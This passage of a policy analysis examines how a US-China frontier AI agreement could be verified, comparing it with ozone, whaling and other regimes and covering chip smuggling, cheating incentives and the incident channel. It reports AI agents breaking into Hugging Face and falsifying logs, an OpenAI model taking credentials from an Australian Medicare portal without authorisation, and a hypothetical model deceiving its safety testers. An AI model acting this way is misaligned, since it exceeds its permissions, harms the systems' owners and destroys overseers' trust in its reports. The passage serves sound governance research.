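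Remote use has no equivalent in the diamond trade. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing anything, and every chip will pass its location check. Epoch estimates that Malaysia imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. The Commerce Department's limits on such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the limits require licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. A data centre can also need a licence if it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. Enforcement requires knowing who the customer is as well as where the chip is, and the customer may be a shell company. Banks have faced the same problem of identifying a company's real owners for decades.

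Chinese production is the hardest gap to close from outside. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make, so records that begin at TSMC will not include them. China still buys much of its chipmaking equipment from the United States and its allies, but it is installing its own etching and cleaning tools on its production lines. The defence package also contains the Match Act, which would press American allies to restrict equipment sales further. Ansari warns that a few foreign factories may dominate for about as long as it takes to develop and install the hardware that a treaty would require. An agreement signed after their dominance ends would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories from the first day.

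The United States traces chips to keep them from China, its main competitor, whereas the countries that certified diamonds wanted to sell them to everyone. Each new restriction gives China another reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips no foreign registry would list. China would have more reason to join a registry if members gained the right to buy chips, as some proposals for certifying countries would allow, but granting that right would give up part of the lead that the export controls exist to protect.

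## How a frontier AI agreement compares with these regimes

A chip registry could show governments where most of the world's computing power is. Whether they would then keep their promises depends, as in the older regimes, on how much the pivotal states lose by complying and how easily others can see a breach. The table compares frontier AI with those regimes on both points, and on who benefits from compliance, whether members can shut a violator out of a market it needs, and which private actors help. The AI row assumes a demanding agreement, such as a limit on training compute.

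| Regime | Cost to pivotal states | Who benefits | What outsiders can see | Can members shut a violator out? | Private helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Low for rich countries, higher for Russia, China and India | Nearly everyone | The gas in the air, but not always its source | Yes, unless its home market is large | Chemical companies selling substitutes |
| Money laundering | Moderate | Countries that suffer from crime | Laws, court cases and company registers | Yes, if it needs foreign banks | Thousands of banks |
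| Aviation safety | Low | Passengers everywhere | Aircraft at airports, regulators' records | Yes, unless its routes are already closed | Aircraft owners, airlines that need foreign routes |
| Whaling | High for the Soviet Union and Japan | All whaling states, but only later | Almost nothing before 1972 | No | Almost none |
| Tanker equipment | Moderate, and paid by shipowners | Coastal states | The tanks, in any port | Yes, by detaining ships | Insurers, classification societies |
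| Disease outbreaks | High for the country that reports first | All other countries | Rumours, news and laboratory results | No, and travel bans hit honest reporters | Doctors and scientists |
| Rough diamonds | Low for most producers | Peaceful producers and dealers | Certificates, but not where stones came from | Yes, if it is a small producer | Campaign groups, traders |
| Frontier AI | Very high for the United States and China | Everyone, if the danger is real | Large data centres, but not what they compute | China partly, the United States hardly | A few chip and cloud companies, mostly American |

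A demanding AI agreement looks more like the whaling regime than any other in the table, because a pivotal state would gain a lot from cheating and the others could do little to punish it. But large data centres, unlike whaling fleets, stay in one place.

### Who holds the gains

A few countries and companies receive most of the benefits of frontier AI. In the next table, the chip shares and the Chinese revenue comparison come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the figure for the five largest owners comes from Epoch AI's chip ownership data. The counts of notable models come from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The investment figures come from The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and the American revenue figure comes from You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI's most important number*.

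| Measure | United States | China | A few companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power received since 2022 | 72 per cent | About 10 per cent, including its own chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total in late 2025 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 |
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | |
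| Revenue of leading developers | About $105 billion a year | About a tenth of the American figure | OpenAI and Anthropic earn all of the American figure |

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Private investment leaves out state money, which matters more in China. Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms, whereas OpenAI counts only its share, so their combined revenue mixes two accounting methods. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning $175 billion a year in June 2026, two months before their figure for the two companies. The two companies together probably earn about half of the industry total or more. Every other specialised developer, including the Chinese ones, was earning less than $1 billion a year at the last count.

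America's lead over China is smaller in capability than in money and chips. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI's comparison through the end of 2025. Stanford HAI found that, by another measure, the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that American start-ups and large companies are quietly adopting Chinese models to cut costs. China has come this close with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

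All other countries together received about 18 per cent of the computing power. They would lose little under a training limit, but they have few ways to make Washington or Beijing obey it.

### Why the likeliest violators would also be the enforcers

The state with the most chips gains most from breaking a training limit, because it can exceed the limit soonest with equipment it already owns. American market power was useful in the ozone regime because the United States had no reason to cheat. Under an AI agreement, the United States would have the strongest means of punishing other states, because it controls what they need, but it would also have one of the strongest motives to break the rules.

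If the United States secretly exceeded an agreed limit, other countries could not boycott American chips and cloud services, because they depend on them too heavily. Taiwan could in theory stop deliveries from TSMC, but it relies on Washington for its defence. Private companies would be little help, because the largest owners of AI chips would have to report on themselves and their best customers.

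The United States could do more if China broke the limit, although its export controls already impose much of this penalty. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Washington could therefore still threaten Beijing with much more than Beijing could threaten in return.

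China has reason to reject an agreement that only one side can enforce. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). China would take much the same view of a limit that froze today's American lead in AI.

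Enforcement might also fail without either side complaining if both cheated. Japan had little interest in exposing false Soviet whaling records while its own were false. Two governments that each ran a secret training programme would have the same reason not to ask for better inspections.

### What outsiders can see

Analysts can already learn much about AI infrastructure without anyone's permission. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from financial disclosures, capital spending and its own study of large data centres. It has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. In trade records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion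 of smuggled chips.

But totals for a whole country are rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, weighting each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. It is well below the two million chips that Fernholz attributed to Epoch AI, perhaps because the two figures count weaker chips differently. Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent over the internet. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) count only verified Chinese systems and treat the result as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered.

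Seeing what the chips are doing is much harder. Most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors who watched only those companies would miss most of it. Three kinds of activity leave especially few traces:

- Algorithmic progress. A better training method is an idea or a few files of code. Western analysts usually follow Chinese developers through technical papers and news reports, and Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, resorted to the skills that companies advertise for.
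- Internal use. A company can put an unreleased model to work on its own research while the building looks the same from outside. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, programs that write and test software, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.
- Spread-out training. A developer could link chips at several ordinary sites instead of building one large one, though this is harder to do.

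Companies have also become less open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much training data they used or how long training took for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI reports that developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into verifying the declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared uses. They describe six largely independent ways to do this: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. Governments could start on the last three with little preparation, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get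 round the three technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. So for now the chance of detection (p in the earlier condition for cheating) is high for building a giant data centre and low for misusing one.

### How falling compute needs hide training

Less of AI development is visible whenever developers find a way to reach the same capability with less computing power. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models estimates training compute and gives each model a capability score based on many tests. Grok 3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 138.7. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released nine months later, scored 145.1 and took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 83 times fewer.

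This changes what an inspector would have to find. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for training, each chip completes about 2 × 10²¹ operations in a 60-day run.

- Grok 3 would need about 170,000 chips, which draw more than 200 megawatts.
- Kimi K2 Thinking would need about 2,000 chips, which draw about 2.5 megawatts.

Outsiders would easily notice the first site, but the second could fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. A treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 3 but not the more capable model.

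The comparison exaggerates the trend somewhat. Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of computing power for its score, and the estimates cover the model's training but not all the experiments that preceded it. Chinese developers may also catch up through distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Distillation requires that someone has trained the better model first, so it helps a follower more than a secret leader.

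Without an agreement, frontier AI development stays visible because developers keep spending on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that rival governments can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. An agreement could speed up that change. If every developer had to stay under a fixed limit, they could make progress only through better methods, which outsiders cannot see. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability still, and each lower limit would be harder to check. Violations would also be harder to find as the number of chips in the world grows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every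 nine months.

### Could shared fear make the problem benign?

The argument so far is based on the assumption that a breach benefits whoever commits it. Many researchers think that a state racing to build more powerful AI would also endanger itself, because it could lose control of the system or terrorists could use it to make weapons. If so, part of the problem is benign, in that states have their own reasons to comply.

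The earlier condition can include this fear. Let q be the extra chance of a catastrophe that a state creates by breaking the agreement, and D the damage that the catastrophe would do to that state. Cheating then pays when

g − q × D > p × (R + M + A).

Suppose the invented state from earlier, which would gain 200 from cheating and faced an expected penalty of 13.5, would also lose 10,000 in a catastrophe. If its leaders put q at 0.1 per cent, the expected loss from catastrophe is only 10, and they cheat. At 5 per cent it is 500, and they comply even if nobody is watching. With the expected penalty included, the tipping point is a little under 2 per cent. Disagreements about AI risk therefore matter as much as any inspection system, and a treaty does not help much if one government puts q at 5 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent.

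A state's fear of catastrophe also depends on what its rival does. If the rival is racing anyway, catastrophe may happen whatever the state does, and joining the race might add only one percentage point to the risk. That reduces the gain from racing by 100, and the state still races. The same two governments could therefore settle into mutual restraint or into a race, depending on what each expects of the other. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about real policy, noting that restraint by one side could leave it at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger. Inspections can therefore also reassure states that would rather comply.

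Hatz describes a model of the AI race by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that combines the desire for power and fear of catastrophe in nuclear rivalry with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race. In the model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, which is worrying now that China is so near the frontier. Spending on safety can also raise the overall risk, because a state that feels safer may deploy a less mature system sooner. The model is a simplification, but this second result is a reason not to assume that every agreement on safety research would help.

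Other writers doubt that there is a single race to win. According to Hatz, scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. One study she reviews draws on the American and Soviet race to the Moon, in which prestige was a large part of the prize. Recent data from Epoch AI give the doubters some support. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. If rivals catch up within months, a secret lead is worth less, and g is smaller than talk of victory suggests.

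That evidence concerns ordinary leads in the past few years. A lead could last longer if AI systems began to do most of the research on their successors, and even a few months might matter in a military crisis. In any case, governments will act on the gain they expect. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades.

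Hatz reviews an argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Washington and Beijing may share a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. But a ban on publishing powerful models would hurt China more, because leading American companies sell access to closed models while Chinese companies give many of theirs away. The Commission's paper argues that giving models away helps Chinese industry by making AI cheap to use in factories.

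According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Trump and Xi. But the dialogue and incident channel they agreed on required very little of either government. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. A government that believed them would want a halt out of self-interest, but neither Washington nor Beijing acts as if it does.

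### How hard is each obligation?

The five obligations that an AI agreement could contain differ too much to be assessed together, so this table scores each one from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). The scores are judgements about the United States and China as of late 2026.

| Obligation | Gain from breach | Difficulty of seeing a breach | Closest older case | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | 1 | 4 | Disease outbreaks | Mostly benign |
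| Testing standards | 2 | 3 | Aviation safety | Mostly benign |
| Chip accounting | 3 | 2 | Tanker equipment | Mixed |
| Limits on training compute | 4 | 3, and rising | Tanker discharges | Malign |
| A halt | 5 | 4 | Whaling | Malign, unless both sides fear the same catastrophe |

Incident notification scores low on gain because a state gets no lasting advantage from hiding an accident and may need the other side's help to contain it. Accidents that cross a border are likely to come out anyway, but one inside a company is easy to hide. Even an honest government might hesitate to report an accident, because other countries imposed travel bans on South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant.

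Testing resembles aviation safety in that a government's own citizens are often the first to suffer from a careless developer. But cooperation gets harder when it involves technical details. Hatz reviews a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining a safeguard can reveal how the system works. Governments can therefore agree more easily on common test methods than on joint inspection of the models.

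Chip accounting scores best on visibility, since chips are physical and come from few factories. But it would be harder for China to accept than it looks. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, an honest Chinese declaration would list hundreds of thousands of chips that entered the country in breach of American law, and it would help Washington find the suppliers. China is unlikely to declare them without a promise that nobody will use the list that way.

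Under training limits, the gain from cheating is large and the limit has to be updated repeatedly. A halt is simpler in one respect, because any frontier training run would be a breach and inspectors would not have to measure its size. But the chips would still be serving millions of customers, and inspectors would have to distinguish that work from research on the next model.

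## What happens when governments treat AI as national security

How much a government expects to gain from breaking an AI agreement depends partly on how it thinks about the technology. Officials who regard AI as a product with safety risks, like an aircraft, can accept audits and published results, but those who regard it as essential to national survival will resist both and may feel entitled to ignore rules they would otherwise follow.

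Scholars of international relations call this change securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, usually a political leader, declares that something valued faces a threat to its existence. If an audience accepts the claim, the leader can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If not, the claim remains only an attempt at securitization. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, because it concerns what the claim lets a government do.

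The American debate about AI fits this pattern. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). The threat is to America's place in the world, and the audience includes voters, Congress and the AI companies. Congress has largely accepted the claim on chips, but voters have been less willing to make sacrifices for the race. In the midterm elections, supporters of both parties opposed unrestricted data centre construction (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

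Researchers who fear losing control of AI also speak of a threat to survival, but they mean humanity's. They argue for restraint by everyone, whereas Bessent argues for winning. Buzan and colleagues thought claims about a nation or a state usually mobilise people better than claims about humanity, because rivalry with another group strengthens people's sense of belonging to their own.

### Why civilian treaties leave out armed forces

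Governments regularly keep their security services out of civilian agreements. The Chicago Convention exempts military, customs and police aircraft. Governments promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for these exempt aircraft. MARPOL, the treaty that contains the tanker rules, exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, but each party must make those ships follow the treaty as far as is reasonable and practicable without impairing their operations.

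These exemptions persuade states with large armed forces to join. An inspector who boards a warship to look at its oil tanks also learns about its equipment and readiness, and no navy will let a foreign port official detain one of its ships. The exemptions also do fairly little harm to the civilian regimes, because warships and fighter aircraft are a small part of world traffic and easy to tell apart from civilian ships and planes.

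International aviation rules still leave gaps. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. The next year, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) agreed to add an explicit ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but it took effect only in 1998, when enough of them had ratified it. In 2014 Sweden complained that a Russian military plane flying with its transponder off had come dangerously close to a passenger jet.

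Governments can fill such gaps in other ways. In 1987 the US Congress ordered the Navy to stop dumping plastic at sea by the end of 1993, although it later extended the deadline. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding or threatening each other. Naval officers from the two sides met every year to review incidents, even when relations worsened in the 1980s. The Montreal Protocol needed no general military exemption or base inspections because it limited how much of each substance a country could make or import, whoever used it. The American armed forces had to find substitutes for many of their solvents and fire-fighting gases, and they stockpiled the rest.

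An exemption would do much more damage in an AI agreement, because the same chips and models serve civilian and military users. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told American defence and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI and adapt the best commercial and open-source technology, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If a treaty exempted any system that a security agency uses, it could exempt most frontier systems. A government could also exempt a training run of doubtful compliance by giving it a military sponsor.

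### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI already has such exemptions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report to a conference on how they do so. The treaty does not limit how capable a system may be.

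Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. National defence falls outside the treaty altogether, with no such condition. The text gives no outside body the power to decide whether an activity protects national security, so in practice each government decides for itself.

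Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiations over the security clause from interviews with participants. The Biden administration wanted the treaty to cover national security. It expected the treaty to become a global standard and reasoned that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not then join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states, which were arguing at the same time over the EU's own AI Act, insisted that security, intelligence and defence stay under national control. They therefore gave the European Commission, which negotiated for them, no mandate to include security, and the United States gave way.

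The United States prevailed in the dispute over how the treaty should cover private companies. The treaty automatically covers public authorities and companies working for them, but each government chooses how far to apply its obligations to other private actors. Article 3 also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier developer training an unreleased model could therefore fall outside the treaty without invoking national security.

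Secrecy also affected the drafting. Only governments belonged to the group that wrote the text, and the group's documents were classified, partly because negotiating positions had leaked. Campaign groups could comment on drafts but had little time. They still helped secure the wording about international law. Critics can cite that wording, but it gives them no way to inspect anything.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. Hoxtell's chronology lists 16 states and the EU as signatories by September 2025, a year after the treaty opened for signature, but no completed ratifications. The Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU ratify it. Even these mild obligations, with their generous exemptions, have been slow to become law. The United States signed under President Biden, and his successor has shown no interest in international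 AI rules of this kind.

### The order that cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. It lifted the order on 30 June. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, describes the order as an export control directive that cited national security authorities, but does not identify a statute. According to the entry, the order applied only to Anthropic, and the government did not present it as temporary.

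American export law has two features that resemble the order. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But the department had generally regarded remote use of computing power as a service outside those rules, so applying them to customers of an AI model would have extended them considerably. The 2018 export control law also shields most decisions made under it from the usual court challenges to government agencies. If the order rested on that law, it was a clear example of the exceptional measures Buzan and colleagues describe.

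The order did not distinguish between allies and rivals, and read literally, it covered a British government safety tester as well as an engineer in Shanghai. Allies had reason to worry about what else Washington could cut off, and that worry may have added to support for the independent oversight that 21 governments called for in September.

Several proposals for AI agreements would give compliant countries access to advanced models or chips. In the earlier condition for cheating, this access is part of A, the benefit a state forfeits by breaking the rules. It deters cheating only to the extent that the state expects to keep it by complying.

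Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 30 to a country, that breaking the agreement would gain it 10, and that it would be caught and lose access half the time. The expected loss from cheating is 15, which is more than the gain, so the country complies. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of losing access anyway, for reasons unrelated to its conduct, the access it can expect to keep by complying is worth only 18. The expected loss from cheating falls to 9, which is less than the gain, so the country is better off cheating.

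The order probably did little direct harm, because it lasted 18 days and affected one company's models, and customers could switch to another developer. But other American policies are also restrictive. On 20 November President Trump said the government would not let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. Bessent said the same day that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, because it was building its own supply, according to Reuters. A buyer that expects more restrictions has good reason to build its own supply.

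Rewards differ in how quickly a government can withdraw them. It can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, while a chip already installed abroad keeps working. The Multilateral Fund's donors commit money for three years at a time, and its members decide jointly how to spend it. For access to work as a reward, a government must be able to withdraw it for a breach but not for unrelated reasons. The June order gave foreign users no assurance that they would lose access only for a breach.

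### What the channel between Washington and Beijing leaves undefined

American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI before Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in September. They met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American government changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

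The White House gave few terms for the new dialogue and incident channel beyond a promise to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which the Treasury released on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). As described, it would allow such warnings but not require them. Bessent also said the two countries should "harbor no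 illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that, according to China's official account, they promised greater cooperation on AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On his return, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no content, date or method. This was still a change from September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he also told the other APEC leaders that the United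 States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Even the understanding on military AI is loose. Bessent told CNBC in a single sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second phrase would allow an autonomous system to take smaller actions on its own, such as intercepting a drone or shutting down a radar. Neither phrase covers AI that only advises a commander who has seconds to decide.

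The incident channel most needs a threshold for sending a warning. VOA asked several specialists what should trigger one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm. The table applies their ideas to two real incidents and two invented ones.

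| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 700 agents using OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs | Yes | Probably not |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal | No, because Australia is a third country | Probably not |
| Invented: a Chinese company's agent accidentally shuts down an American hospital | Yes | Yes |
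| Invented: a company finds that an unreleased model deceived its safety testers | No | No |

Either trigger would miss the invented deception, although it might matter most to the other side. A lower threshold would catch it but would also require companies to hand over some of their most sensitive research. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Even then, a government that remembers the travel bans that followed South Africa's Omicron report may prefer to wait before reporting an incident.

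Nuclear rivals have solved a similar problem. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They reached this agreement eight years after opening their hotline, and a possible nuclear explosion is much easier to define than a serious AI incident.

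The channel also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office. The two sides may also want different things from the channel. In the earlier talks, China treated AI dialogue as one more part of the general relationship, like climate talks, while the American side saw it as specialised risk management, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. If Beijing still sees AI talks as part of the general relationship, it could suspend the channel during a crisis over Taiwan or chips, when an AI accident would be most dangerous.

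### Does fear bring rivals to the table?

Security fears can also produce agreements. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. By the following August they had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government still regarded the other as a mortal threat, and the fear of war made them negotiate.

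Something similar, though much milder, happened in 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, Anthropic's new model, led to quiet discussions that May about reviving talks on an emergency channel. The Trump administration had shown little interest in the dialogue it inherited, despite specialists' general warnings about AI risks, but changed its mind after the appearance of a model with evident uses for attackers.

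Bessent gave another reason for the talks that month. He did not think the two countries would be talking if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If the talks depend on an American lead, Washington has a reason to keep racing while it negotiates. China would find it hard to accept limits that preserve that lead, just as the Soviet Union found it hard to accept the Baruch Plan.

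The 1963 test ban also shows that agreements based on fear tend to stop at what each side can verify from outside. Each side could detect most explosions above ground from beyond the other's territory, using air samples and other instruments. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted on-site inspections. It asked for seven a year, the Soviet Union offered two or three, and the treaty left out underground testing. The two countries later carried out more than a thousand underground tests. For AI, rivals can observe large data centres from a distance, but they would need inspectors inside to see what the chips are doing, and a security ministry is least likely to admit them.

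Secrecy also silences the kind of outsiders who exposed violations in older international regimes. Independent scientists detected illegal CFC-11 emissions, a surgeon in Beijing revealed the true number of SARS cases, and Soviet biologists kept the whaling records their government had hidden. If governments classify the results of AI tests, an engineer who publishes them may go to prison. Foreign assessors like those FATF and ICAO use would have no more access than journalists.

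To avoid some of this, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping the talks technical, with regular exchanges between government specialists on assessing and reducing AI risks, no bargaining, and red lines only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. The annual meetings of US and Soviet naval officers after 1972 suggest that such contacts can survive bad relations. They worked partly because warships change slowly and a captain's dangerous manoeuvre is visible to the other crew. But AI specialists would be discussing models that may be obsolete by the next meeting, and each side would have to take the other's word about what happened in its laboratories.

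Security fears therefore seem more useful for starting talks than for getting governments to comply with an agreement. Within months, these fears led an administration hostile to global rules to accept an incident channel. But the same officials say that losing the AI race would make everything else irrelevant. That belief raises the gain they expect from breaking a limit on AI and gives them reason to keep out anyone who might catch them.

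## Telling incapacity from deliberate violation

A body that finds a breach of an AI agreement has to decide whether the state could have complied, because aid suits a state that cannot comply and penalties suit one that will not. Aid to a cheating government subsidises the cheating, and with AI it could also hand over chips or technical knowledge. Penalties leave a state that has no regulator with less money to build one. Chayes and Chayes disagree with Downs and colleagues about whether incapacity or deliberate violation is more common, but the answer would not settle a particular case. Some breaches have both causes, as when Russia lacked the money to close its CFC plants and also earned foreign currency by running them.

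### An agent in a government health portal

Incapacity can be hard to tell from deliberate violation even when a company admits what happened, as an incident in Australia shows. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the model had trouble finding the data, it accessed non-public files without authorisation on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), these included internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, but it found unauthorised activity at three other Australian public bodies.

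No AI treaty applied to the incident, so no international body investigated it. The dates are unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline.

| Date in 2026 (Canberra time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model reaches the non-public files (18 June in the United States) |
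| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's disclosure becomes public |
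| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testifies to a parliamentary committee in Sydney |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, which may only reflect the time difference. Either way, Australia heard nothing for 83 days. OpenAI apparently did not know for the first 54 days but knew for the last 29.

### What the company knew and what the delay meant

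A treaty body would have to judge the two periods separately. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the wider search. That supports the claim that it could not easily have found the breach sooner. But Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours. If OpenAI could build such an alarm within a few months of the first breach, it could probably have built one before it.

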